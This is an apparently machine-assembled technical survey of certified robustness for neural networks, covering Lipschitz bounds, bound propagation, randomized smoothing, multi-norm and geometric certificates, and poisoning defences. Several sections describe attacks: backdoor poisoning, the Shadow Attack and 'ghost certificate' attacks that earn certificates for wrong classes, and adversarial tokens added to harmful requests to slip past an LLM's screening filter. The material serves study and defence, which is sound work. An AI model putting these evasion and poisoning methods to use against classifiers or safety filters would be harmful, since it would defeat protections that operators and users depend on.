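For example, a network with L = 1 might score "cat" at 2.1 and "dog" at 1.4. The margin is 0.7, so the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The √2 is needed because the attacker can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. If the scores move by a total L2 distance d, the margin shrinks most when the movement is split equally between them, and it then shrinks by √2 · d. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) give versions for other norms. For L-infinity, the factor is 2.

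This calculation takes only one run of the network, but the defender must know L. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid upper bound on L, but it is often far too high. For example, if one layer doubles one number and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the two layers change nothing, so the true constant is 1. Over dozens of layers, such overestimates can shrink the certified radius to almost nothing.

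A large margin does not certify a radius unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same small image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07 from the image. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24.

Designers avoid the loose product of Lipschitz constants by using layers that never stretch distances, such as orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Hu and colleagues trained their LipNeXt networks with an algorithm that keeps these matrices orthogonal, apart from small numerical errors that it corrects periodically.

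They also had to replace convolution, the usual way for image networks to combine neighbouring pixels using a grid of weights. For a single channel whose edges wrap around, they proved that a convolution preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its data horizontally or vertically between rotations.

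The network also has to learn wide margins, or its certificates will be valid but cover only a tiny radius. A common training method penalises every example whose margin is below √2 · L · ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to certify.

The same reasoning explains randomized smoothing. Brau and colleagues explained that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input. The difference between two classes' values therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit. Dividing the difference at a given input by 2/σ gives the radius Cohen and colleagues proved.

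### Bound propagation

Bound propagation works on ordinary networks. The defender starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible result. A network small enough to check by hand has one input, two neurons and one score:

score = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 0.2.

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For the input x = 1, the score is 0.8, and a positive score means class A. Suppose the attacker can change x by up to 0.5, to anything between 0.5 and 1.5.

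1. The first neuron, ReLU(x), lies between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. For the second neuron, x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The score is at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2 and at most 1.5 − 0 − 0.2 = 1.3.

The range includes negative scores, so the defender gets no certificate. If the attacker can change x by only 0.3, the same steps put the score between 0.2 and 1.1, which certifies class A. The method certifies every radius below 0.4, but the true robustness radius is 0.8, because the score stays positive until x reaches 0.2.

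The method loses half the radius because it treats the neurons as independent. It got −0.2 by combining the first neuron's value at x = 0.5 with the second neuron's value at x = 1.5. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the second neuron never exceeds the straight line 0.5x − 0.25. The score is therefore at least 0.5x + 0.05, which is never below 0.3 on this interval, so the defender can certify a radius of 0.5. Replacing a kinked function with straight-line limits is called relaxation. It gives the exact minimum in this example, but in large networks the slack usually accumulates from layer to layer.

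### Why complete verification is NP-complete

A complete verifier always either proves that no allowed change alters the class or finds one that does. In the small network, it can split the range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Between 0.5 and 1 the neuron is off and the score is x − 0.2, which is at least 0.3. Between 1 and 1.5 it is on and the score is always 0.8. The network is linear within each case, so the exact minimum is easy to find. But 50 neurons that could each be on or off give up to 2^50 cases, about a quadrillion. Efficient verifiers rule out many cases at once, but sometimes too many remain to check.

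Brau and colleagues cited a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and others that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and so as hard as 3-SAT, the logic problem that the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns. Checking a claimed counterexample takes only one run of the network.

To see why, one can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. Give the network one input per variable, all starting at 0.5, and let the attacker change each by up to 0.5, so that it can reach 0 for "false" or 1 for "true". For the clause "a or b or not c", the network calculates

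1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up these results and subtracts x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for every input x, a penalty that is zero only at 0 and 1. The total can reach the number of clauses only if a choice of true and false values satisfies them all. If the network changes class at exactly that total, the attacker can succeed only if the formula has a solution.

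A fast complete verifier for every ReLU network would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 isn't fast enough, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. However, NP-completeness is about the hardest networks, and many networks are easier to verify.

### Cost, certainty and model size

| Method | Guarantee | Work for each input | Models it has reached |
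|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with high probability | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs | Any model cheap enough to run that often |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Certain | One run | 2 billion parameters, with a special design |
| Bound propagation | Certain | Bounds for every layer | Mostly small networks |
| Complete verification | Certain, and always gives an answer | Up to exponential in the number of neurons | About 100,000 neurons in 2019 |

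"Certain" here refers to the mathematics, in exact arithmetic.

Certifying a picture by smoothing is slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports about three minutes per picture on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adding a diffusion model raised this to about 26 minutes, and a more elaborate version called DensePure took 36. Classifying a picture without certifying it is much faster. Cohen and colleagues did it in 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, although the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% with 10,000 votes.

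Lin and colleagues sped up certification by as much as 494 times on small devices by running the network once and estimating mathematically how noise would affect its answer. They argued that this keeps the formal guarantee, but the votes come from an approximation of the network. If the approximation overstates p_A, the certified radius can be too large.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* reports that, for networks that label every pixel in a picture, Lipschitz certificates were about 600 times faster than smoothing and took less than a tenth of a second for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture. Formal verification is much further from handling such tasks. At the end of 2025, leading verification competitions included only simple pixel-labelling networks with fewer than a million parameters.

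### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the leading methods for the L2 norm. The table gives recent L2 results for both methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

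| Pictures | Method | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.25 | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
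| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2.0 | 40% | 68% |

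On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies nearly three times as many pictures as the Lipschitz network, which has 2 billion parameters. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of about a quarter, the two methods certify similar shares of pictures, but the Lipschitz network is much more accurate on unaltered ones. That network has 512 million parameters and was trained on additional computer-generated pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

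The ImageNet results for smoothing come from only 100 test pictures, so the 64% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues called their results the best so far, but Emmanouilidis and colleagues listed 67.0% at radius 1 for DensePure, a 2022 method. The difference is too small to show which is better. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues' own table also shows a 2019 method still ahead at radius 0.25, with 74.9%. Progress is clearer at larger radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%.

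Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant near each input instead of proving an upper bound. An estimate that is too low makes the radius too large, so their results are not strict certificates. They reported 84.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, with a clean accuracy of 90.1%, which would otherwise be the best result by a wide margin.

Certification still reduces accuracy. The base classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gets 88.6% of ImageNet pictures right before smoothing. For the Lipschitz approach, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class part of ImageNet by making each layer four times as wide. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement. More data helps too, but Brau and colleagues cited a finding that doubling the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

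### How far certificates reach language models

Language models use attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another, and such products have no Lipschitz constant. For instance, the function x² changes by about 2 per unit near x = 1 but by about 200 per unit near x = 100. Researchers have designed forms of attention that do have a constant, but it grows with the length of the text. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, judged the resulting bounds meaningless for texts of several thousand tokens (word fragments). In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer, the type of network that uses attention, with Lipschitz certificates as large as those for convolutional networks.

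Text also needs a different measure of distance, because a word can't be changed by a small fraction. Brau and colleagues described a method that certifies a text classifier in a single run and measures the radius in edits, such as inserted or deleted tokens.

Another method, erase-and-check, protects a filter that screens requests before they reach a language model. Delattre and Cao explained how it handles an attacker who adds up to d tokens to a harmful request to get it past the filter. The defender runs the filter on the request and on versions of it with up to d tokens removed, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

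If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, d + 1 checks are enough. If she can add them anywhere, removing up to three tokens from a 100-token request already gives 166,751 versions to check. Checking so many also makes it more likely that the filter will flag some version of a harmless request.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that detects network intrusions, and certifies it against small changes to numerical features of the traffic. In tests, the share of correct answers that survived an attack on the model was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified accuracy. Certified accuracy has a larger denominator, because it also counts inputs that the model got wrong before any attack. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so stronger ones might have narrowed the gap.

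All these certificates cover a choice among fixed classes, such as whether to block a request. Delattre and Cao considered it still intractable to certify a language model's behavior for every way an attacker might reword a prompt, partly because a small change to a prompt has no clear definition.

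## Input changes that a certified radius does not cover

An out-of-model attack can evade a certified radius by making a change that is larger than the radius or small only in another norm. It can also make a change that no norm measures well, such as rotating a picture, changing the lighting, rewording a sentence or placing an object in the scene.

Cullen and colleagues pointed out that certified radii are often too small to cover changes that people cannot see. A radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data, because there may be many other genuine pictures within an L2 distance of 2 from a given one, or none. An attacker who leaves the certified region may even reach a picture that has a certificate for the wrong class.

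### Converting a radius to another norm

Suppose an input consists of d numbers and a defender has certified a radius r_p in the L-p norm. By a theorem of Cullen and colleagues, the certificate covers every change in the L-q norm only up to the size

r_q = min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r_p,

where 1/q counts as 0 for L-infinity. Some larger changes lie outside the certified region, and an attack may exist among them.

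Converting an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius divides it by √d, where d is the number of values in the input, because small changes to many values add up. In the three-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.029 produces an L2 change of 0.05. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.021 produces an L2 change of 1.16, the radius from the smoothing example.

| Certificate | Colour picture | L1 covered | L2 covered | L-infinity covered |
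|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.16 | 32 by 32 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 5.3/255 |
| L2, 1.16 | 224 by 224 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.76/255 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Either size | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Image files usually store brightness in whole steps of 1/255. An L-infinity radius of 0.76/255 is less than one step, so the original is the only such image within that radius. The L2 certificate still covers much larger changes to a few pixels.

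Researchers often test L-infinity changes of 8/255. To cover all of these changes by converting an L2 guarantee, a defender would need an L2 radius of 1.74 for the small picture and 12.2 for the large one. The smoothing results for ImageNet in the previous section only go up to a radius of 2.

A better conversion formula would not solve this problem for randomized smoothing. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) cites several proofs that ordinary smoothing cannot certify large L-infinity radii for high-dimensional inputs without losing accuracy. The achievable radius again shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

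Those proofs assume that the defender knows only the vote shares at the input. Mohapatra and colleagues also estimated how fast the winning class's share changes as the input moves, and the direction in which it falls fastest. The certified region then extends further in the other directions. An attacker limited only by L2 size can always move in the direction of fastest fall, so L2 radii hardly grew. An attacker limited by L1 size, or confined to one colour channel, often can't move straight in that direction, and the radii for these attackers grew substantially.

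### Similar pictures that lie far apart

Adding 0.1 to every value of the 32 by 32 picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes it brighter, but people still see the same picture. The L2 distance between the brightened picture and the original is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, nearly five times the certified radius of 1.16. For the 224 by 224 picture, the distance is 38.8.

Smoothing can't cover such distances by adding more noise. With 100,000 votes, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, so a radius of 5.5 would need a σ of nearly 1.5, on a scale where the whole range from black to white is 1. The larger picture would need a σ of about 10, and no classifier could recognise anything under that much noise.

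Shifting a picture can put it even further from the original. If a camera movement shifts a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white one turns black. By any of the norms, the new picture is as far from the old one as an all-white picture is from an all-black one. Ordinary photographs are smoother, so a shift changes them less, but sharp edges have the same effect on a smaller scale.

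Models do change their answers under such alterations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on images that were shifted, padded or rotated by 30 degrees but that a person would still easily recognise. Rotating or shifting a picture can change the right answer to a question about where things are, so the study also tested changes that leave the layout alone. These changed the models' answers to a similar extent.

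Certificates that count edits to a text have the same problem. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, so a certificate for a few edits may cover sentences that should get a different answer. It may also leave out sentences that should get the same answer, such as "I enjoyed watching it", which means much the same as the original but shares no words with it.

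### Choosing the metric after training

A defender who trains a robust classifier has to choose in advance a metric for measuring input changes. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some tasks, a small classifier can be robust if its trainer knows the metric, but no small classifier is robust if the attacker chooses the metric after training.

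Their metrics assign a weight to each feature of the input. The weights of the features the attacker alters must add up to less than 1, so she cannot alter a feature with weight 1. Every other feature has weight 1/n, where n is the number of features, so she can alter all of these at once.

Döttling and colleagues illustrated the idea with a task that has two classes, 0 and 1. Each input consists of three ciphertexts, which encrypt the class under different secret keys. Under each metric, the attacker can alter only one of the three. A classifier that stores all three keys can decrypt the ciphertexts and take a majority vote, which is always right because at least two ciphertexts are unaltered.

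Suppose the classifier has room for only one key. If the trainer knows the metric, he stores the key to a protected ciphertext, and the classifier is still always right. If he doesn't know the metric, the attacker finds the ciphertext the classifier relies on, picks a metric that leaves it unprotected, and replaces it with an encryption of the opposite class. The classifier can't decrypt the other two, so it gives the wrong answer.

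The full proof uses n ciphertexts and very long random keys. Under the encryption scheme, nobody can use a key without storing essentially all of it. To find out which keys the classifier has, the attacker sends it many inputs with one ciphertext switched and checks whether its accuracy changes. A classifier with room for fewer than half the keys can depend on fewer than half the ciphertexts, and some metric leaves all of those unprotected. With 10,000 features, a classifier that is robust in all of these metrics must therefore be thousands of times as large as one built for a known metric.

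The theorem assumes that the encryption is secure, which follows from standard cryptographic assumptions. It also assumes that the classifier runs in feasible time and that the attacker can query it before choosing a metric. The classifier's size must also be limited, because a classifier large enough to store all the keys is robust under any metric the attacker picks.

Photographs may not behave in the same way. Each ciphertext is unreadable without its own key, and one key doesn't help decrypt the next. The pixels of a photograph carry overlapping information, so a model may learn features that survive changes measured in several metrics. The theorem rules out a training method that works for every task, but a particular task may still allow a small classifier that is robust in all the metrics its users care about. Cryptographers faced a similar difficulty when they had to specify in advance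 what a device could leak.

### Certifying several norms at once

The natural response is to certify more kinds of change. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, first measured how well certificates carry over from one norm to another. For CIFAR-10, they chose radii of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 1 in L1, so that none of the three regions contained another. The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly, first without any change and then with a certificate.

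| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For L-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| For L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| For both, from the start | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| For L-infinity, then both | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The model trained only for L2 has no L-infinity certificates. This is less surprising given that an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74, three and a half times the size the model was trained for. A certified accuracy of zero does not mean that every attack would succeed.

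Jiang and colleagues trained the other two models on changes in both norms and encouraged similar safety margins in each. This raised the share of images certified in all three norms from 3.5% to as much as 29.3%. Clean accuracy was between 2 and 12 percentage points lower than with L-infinity training alone, and at least 29 points lower than with L2 training alone.

The tradeoff was smaller when the changes were smaller. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the L-infinity size was 1/255 and the L2 size was 0.14. The best multi-norm model certified 23.5% of pictures in all three norms, compared with 12.9% for the model trained only for L-infinity. Its clean accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 28.3% for the L-infinity model and 36.2% for the L2 model.

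Training for several norms also helped somewhat against synonym substitution. Jiang and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and applied this training to its internal representations. They considered certifying a model of that size infeasible, so they attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. Its accuracy under attack was 17.6%, compared with about 10% for models trained for one norm and 50% for guessing.

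### Rotations, patches and changes described in words

A rotation can alter thousands of pixel values, but it has only one parameter, the angle. A verifier can therefore work out which pictures the allowed angles produce and ignore most others. Noémie Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this, Super-DeepG, and describe it in *Certified geometric robustness*. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

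Super-DeepG divides the range of angles into short intervals. In each interval, it encloses the brightness of every pixel between two straight lines, then passes these limits through the network by bound propagation.

It finds the lines by testing a few angles, but the brightness might dip below the lower line between those angles. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.40 at 0°, 0.46 at 0.5° and 0.50 at 1°. The line 0.40 + 0.10θ, where θ is the angle in degrees, lies on or below all three values. Every angle from 0° to 1° is within 0.25° of a tested one. If the gap between the brightness and the line changes by at most 0.08 per degree, the brightness can fall at most 0.02 below the line, so lowering the line by 0.02 keeps it at or below the brightness across the whole interval.

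A network classified 74 of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65 of those against every rotation of up to 10 degrees either way. It took 1.9 seconds per picture, while an earlier tool, DeepG, took about 40 minutes per picture and also certified 65. Part of the speedup came from using a graphics processor, which DeepG couldn't do. Larger tasks are still difficult. Super-DeepG certified 18% of pictures against rotations of up to 5 degrees for a TinyImageNet network that had no special training for rotations.

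These certificates don't involve chance, but each covers only one kind of transformation. The same mathematics also works for combinations, and Jiang and colleagues certified some using a different tool. One combined a rotation of up to 1 degree with changes of 1% in scale and contrast and 0.001 in brightness. They certified 28% of the CIFAR-10 pictures against it with the best multi-norm model and none with the L2 model. But the L2 model did best against rotations of up to 10 degrees alone, with 37%.

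An object placed in the scene can completely alter a small region of the image. Changing all 12 colour values in even a 2-by-2-pixel patch from 0 to 1 produces an L2 change of 3.5. Jiang and colleagues could not certify any CIFAR-10 pictures against such patches with either of their single-norm models, but they certified 16% with their best multi-norm model.

Other methods deal with patches by voting. In 2020 Levine and Feizi introduced derandomized smoothing, in which each vote depends on only part of the picture. For example, a defender might classify a 32 by 32 picture 32 times, each time showing the model a different band of four neighbouring columns, with the last column counting as a neighbour of the first. A patch two columns wide can touch at most five of these bands. If "cat" beats "dog" by 20 votes to 8, an attacker can at worst change the result to 15 against 13, so the prediction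 is safe whatever the patch looks like. A patch five columns wide could touch eight bands, enough to overturn the vote. The method also lowers accuracy, since the model sees only an eighth of the picture at a time.

Some changes have no obvious parameter such as an angle or a width. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to describe changes of colour, style, texture or background, and computes how far each can go before the predicted class might change. For instance, as a picture of a samosa becomes more "round", the model starts to call it a gyoza. Such changes have no standard numerical measure, so checking that a prompt produces the intended change relies partly on inspecting examples. If it doesn't, the certificate covers a different change from the one the user intended.

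### Poisoned training data

All the certificates so far concern changes to the input of a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the training data. In a backdoor attack, she changes both the training data and the input, for example by teaching the model to associate a small mark with a certain class and later adding the mark to an input. An ordinary certificate for the resulting model is still true, but the attacker has influenced how that model behaves.

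*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four limits on a backdoor attacker: how many training examples she alters, how far she changes each one, whether she may change its label, and how far she changes the input at test time. A prediction is certified if no attack within all four limits can change it.

One defence extends randomized smoothing to the training data. It trains many models, each on a small random sample of the data with noise added, and has them vote on a noisy copy of the input. If each sample contains 100 examples and the attacker has altered 1% of the data, about 37% of the samples contain no altered examples. In the other samples, the noise partly obscures the alterations.

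Rose and Oprea tested this on handwritten digits. In the simpler version of the task, the models told ones from sevens, and the attacker could change each poisoned example and the test input by an L2 distance of up to 1. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the defence still had a certified accuracy of more than 45%. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but trains on the whole data set, could certify nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

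Even so, 45% is a modest result for a two-class task. A program that always answers "one" would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not change its answer. The comparison with RAB shows that sampling the data helps a great deal, but it does not show that the certificate is strong enough to rely on.

The limit on the size of each change also helps only when it is strict. With all ten digits, Rose and Oprea could certify against considerably more poisoned examples when they limited each change to an L2 size of 1 than when they set no limit. At a limit of 2, the advantage had almost disappeared. Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since it required training 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

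This attacker may alter training examples but not add or remove any. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives certificates for a limited number of additions or deletions, and separately for small L2 changes to a limited number of examples. The certificates rely on differential privacy, which bounds how much any one example can influence the trained model. According to the paper, this guarantee can make the model less useful. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) covers poisoning when someone adapts an existing model to a new task, with limits on both the number of poisoned examples and the size of each change.

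### Features that a network attacker controls

A defender can also make a certificate more relevant by excluding changes the attacker cannot make. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* divides the features of a network connection into three groups. An attacker directly controls some of them, such as the sizes of the packets she sends. She can influence others, such as average traffic rates, only through sustained behaviour. The rest, such as how much data a server sends back, depend on the other machine or the network.

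The method adds noise only to the features that the attacker directly controls, which are 14 of the 25 in CIC-IDS-2018, a dataset of recorded network traffic. With noise on only those features, one language model abstained on 8% of connections instead of 68%, and its certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05 rose from 4% to 76%.

Most of that improvement came from a mismatch in the comparison. The model had been trained with noise on the 14 controllable features, so noise on all 25 lowered its accuracy. A model trained with noise on every feature reached 57%, 19 points below the targeted method. On another data set, HIKARI-2021, the same kind of model did better with noise on every feature, at 99% against 82%. So limiting the noise to controllable features doesn't reliably raise certified accuracy. Its main benefit is that the certificate matches what the attacker can do.

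An L-infinity limit also converts to a smaller L2 radius when the input has fewer features. The attacks in the study's threat model could change every controllable feature by up to 0.05, which is an L-infinity limit. To cover them all, an L2 certificate needs a radius of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. The two language models tested had correct, certified predictions at that radius for 69% and 55% of the CIC-IDS-2018 connections. The conversion multiplies the limit by 3.7 for 14 features, compared with 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

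On a third data set, RT-IoT2022, the standard training failed, with certified accuracy of 4% and 10% at radius 0.05. Training on twice as many noisy copies raised these figures to 76% and 69%. Each certificate takes 200 runs of an 8-billion-parameter language model, which is too slow to check traffic as it arrives.

The certificate assumes that all the other features stay exactly the same. An attacker who sends more packets may also change the average traffic rate, which belongs to the second group. The guarantee then no longer applies.

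Evidence about what real attackers change is scarce. The division into three groups comes from the rules of network protocols, not from observing intruders trying to evade a detector. In an earlier study by the same researcher, attacks that altered only controllable features succeeded more than 60% of the time on several data sets, but these were also experiments on recorded traffic. Jiang and colleagues named cybersecurity, video recognition and social media filtering as areas where attacks in several norms have appeared, but did not estimate how common they are.

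Researchers study changes that are small under some norm because, according to Cullen and colleagues, such attacks are easy to construct, apply to many kinds of system and fit common ideas about what people can perceive. An intruder, however, has no particular reason to keep her traffic close to an earlier version, since nobody will compare the two. She only needs the new version to get past the detector and still carry out the attack.

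## Certificates issued for wrong answers

An intruder who alters her traffic enough to get past a detector may receive a certificate for the altered traffic. The certificate would show that the detector labels all similar traffic "harmless", which can be true whether or not the label is correct.

In the extreme case, a useless model earns a certificate for every input by always returning the same class. In an example from Cullen and colleagues, 75% of the noisy copies vote for that class. With a σ of 0.5, the smoothing formula then gives every input a certified radius of 0.34.

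Cullen and colleagues stated the general point as a theorem: a certificate can accompany a correct or an incorrect class, so its existence gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. A certifier computes the radius from the model and the current input, without using the true class or the input's history. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a company using the classifier doesn't know the correct labels of the images it receives.

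Suppose the company's classifier receives a picture and returns "cat" with a radius of 0.5. If someone altered the picture by less than 0.5 before it reached the classifier, the classifier would have returned "cat" for the original as well. But "cat" can still be wrong, because the original may show a dog that the classifier mistakes for a cat even without any alteration, or someone may have altered the picture by more than 0.5.

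An attacker who wants a certificate for the wrong class has to make a fairly large change to the image. If the original image has a certified radius of 0.4 for the right class and she wants a radius of 0.6 for the wrong one, she must move the image by at least 1.0. Otherwise the two certified regions would overlap, and some inputs would have to belong to both classes.

### The Shadow Attack

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) were the first to show that such changes can still look natural. They searched for smooth changes, with no fixed limit on L2 size, that lighten or darken parts of a picture without shifting its colours much, as a shadow would. To attack randomized smoothing, they looked for pictures whose noisy copies nearly all got the same wrong class.

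The less restricted form of the attack succeeded on every picture for which the classifier had not abstained. The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered and attacked pictures.

| Pictures | σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
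| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that the attacked pictures had larger radii on average than unaltered ones, but on ImageNet this was true only at the lowest noise level. To save time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a longer search might have found larger radii. On CIFAR-10, stronger training raised the average radius of unaltered pictures at σ = 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.60, but attacked pictures still averaged 0.65.

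The small failure rate of randomized smoothing doesn't explain these results, because the attack also worked on networks certified by bound propagation, whose guarantees are deterministic. On CIFAR-10, for an L-infinity radius of 8/255, bound propagation certified the wrong class for about 33% of the attacked images and the right class for only 28% to 29% of the unaltered ones.

The theorems all held. Ghiasi and colleagues pointed out that the certificate's statement is "still technically correct", since the attacked picture lies further from the original than the certified radius. They concluded that people should be cautious about treating a certificate as a sign that the label is right.

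### Ghost certificates

The Shadow Attack often needed changes with an L2 norm of about 13 on ImageNet. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reported an attack that needs much smaller changes. The attack changes only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier, and it follows the outlines of objects.

In one of their examples, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed the picture by an L2 distance of 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong class. The new attack obtained a radius of 1.23 with a change of 4. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 4 would alter each value by less than three brightness steps out of 255. The sampling formula gives a radius of 1.23 for a unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies with a σ of 0.5 and an α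 of 0.001. The classifier therefore probably gave all the noisy copies of the altered picture the same wrong label.

Vo and colleagues tested three smoothing defences: a single network, an ensemble of three networks, and the diffusion-based DensePure. For each defence and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet pictures that the defence had classified correctly and certified. They allowed the attacker, who knew everything about the model, to make L2 changes of between 2 and 10.

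At a σ of 0.25, the new attack fooled the ensemble on nearly all pictures, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong class, the new attack succeeded on over 80% of pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure, the new attack succeeded on 30% to 100% of pictures, depending on the size of the change, and the Shadow Attack on 30% to 65%.

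The radii for wrong answers were close to or larger than those of the originals against the single network, but smaller against the ensemble at a σ of 1.0.

The evidence that the changes are hard to see is also limited. Vo and colleagues asked people online which of two attacked pictures looked more natural, and 58% to 74% chose the one from the new attack over the one from the Shadow Attack. They didn't ask anyone to tell an attacked picture from its original.

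### When the right answer changes within the radius

A certificate can also guarantee a wrong answer when the attacker stays inside the certified radius. The attacker alters the picture so that people see a different class, but the certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues called such pictures invariance adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

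One model tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a certified accuracy of 87% for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That limit is large enough for an attacker to fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. She can do this selectively to erase one stroke and suggest another.

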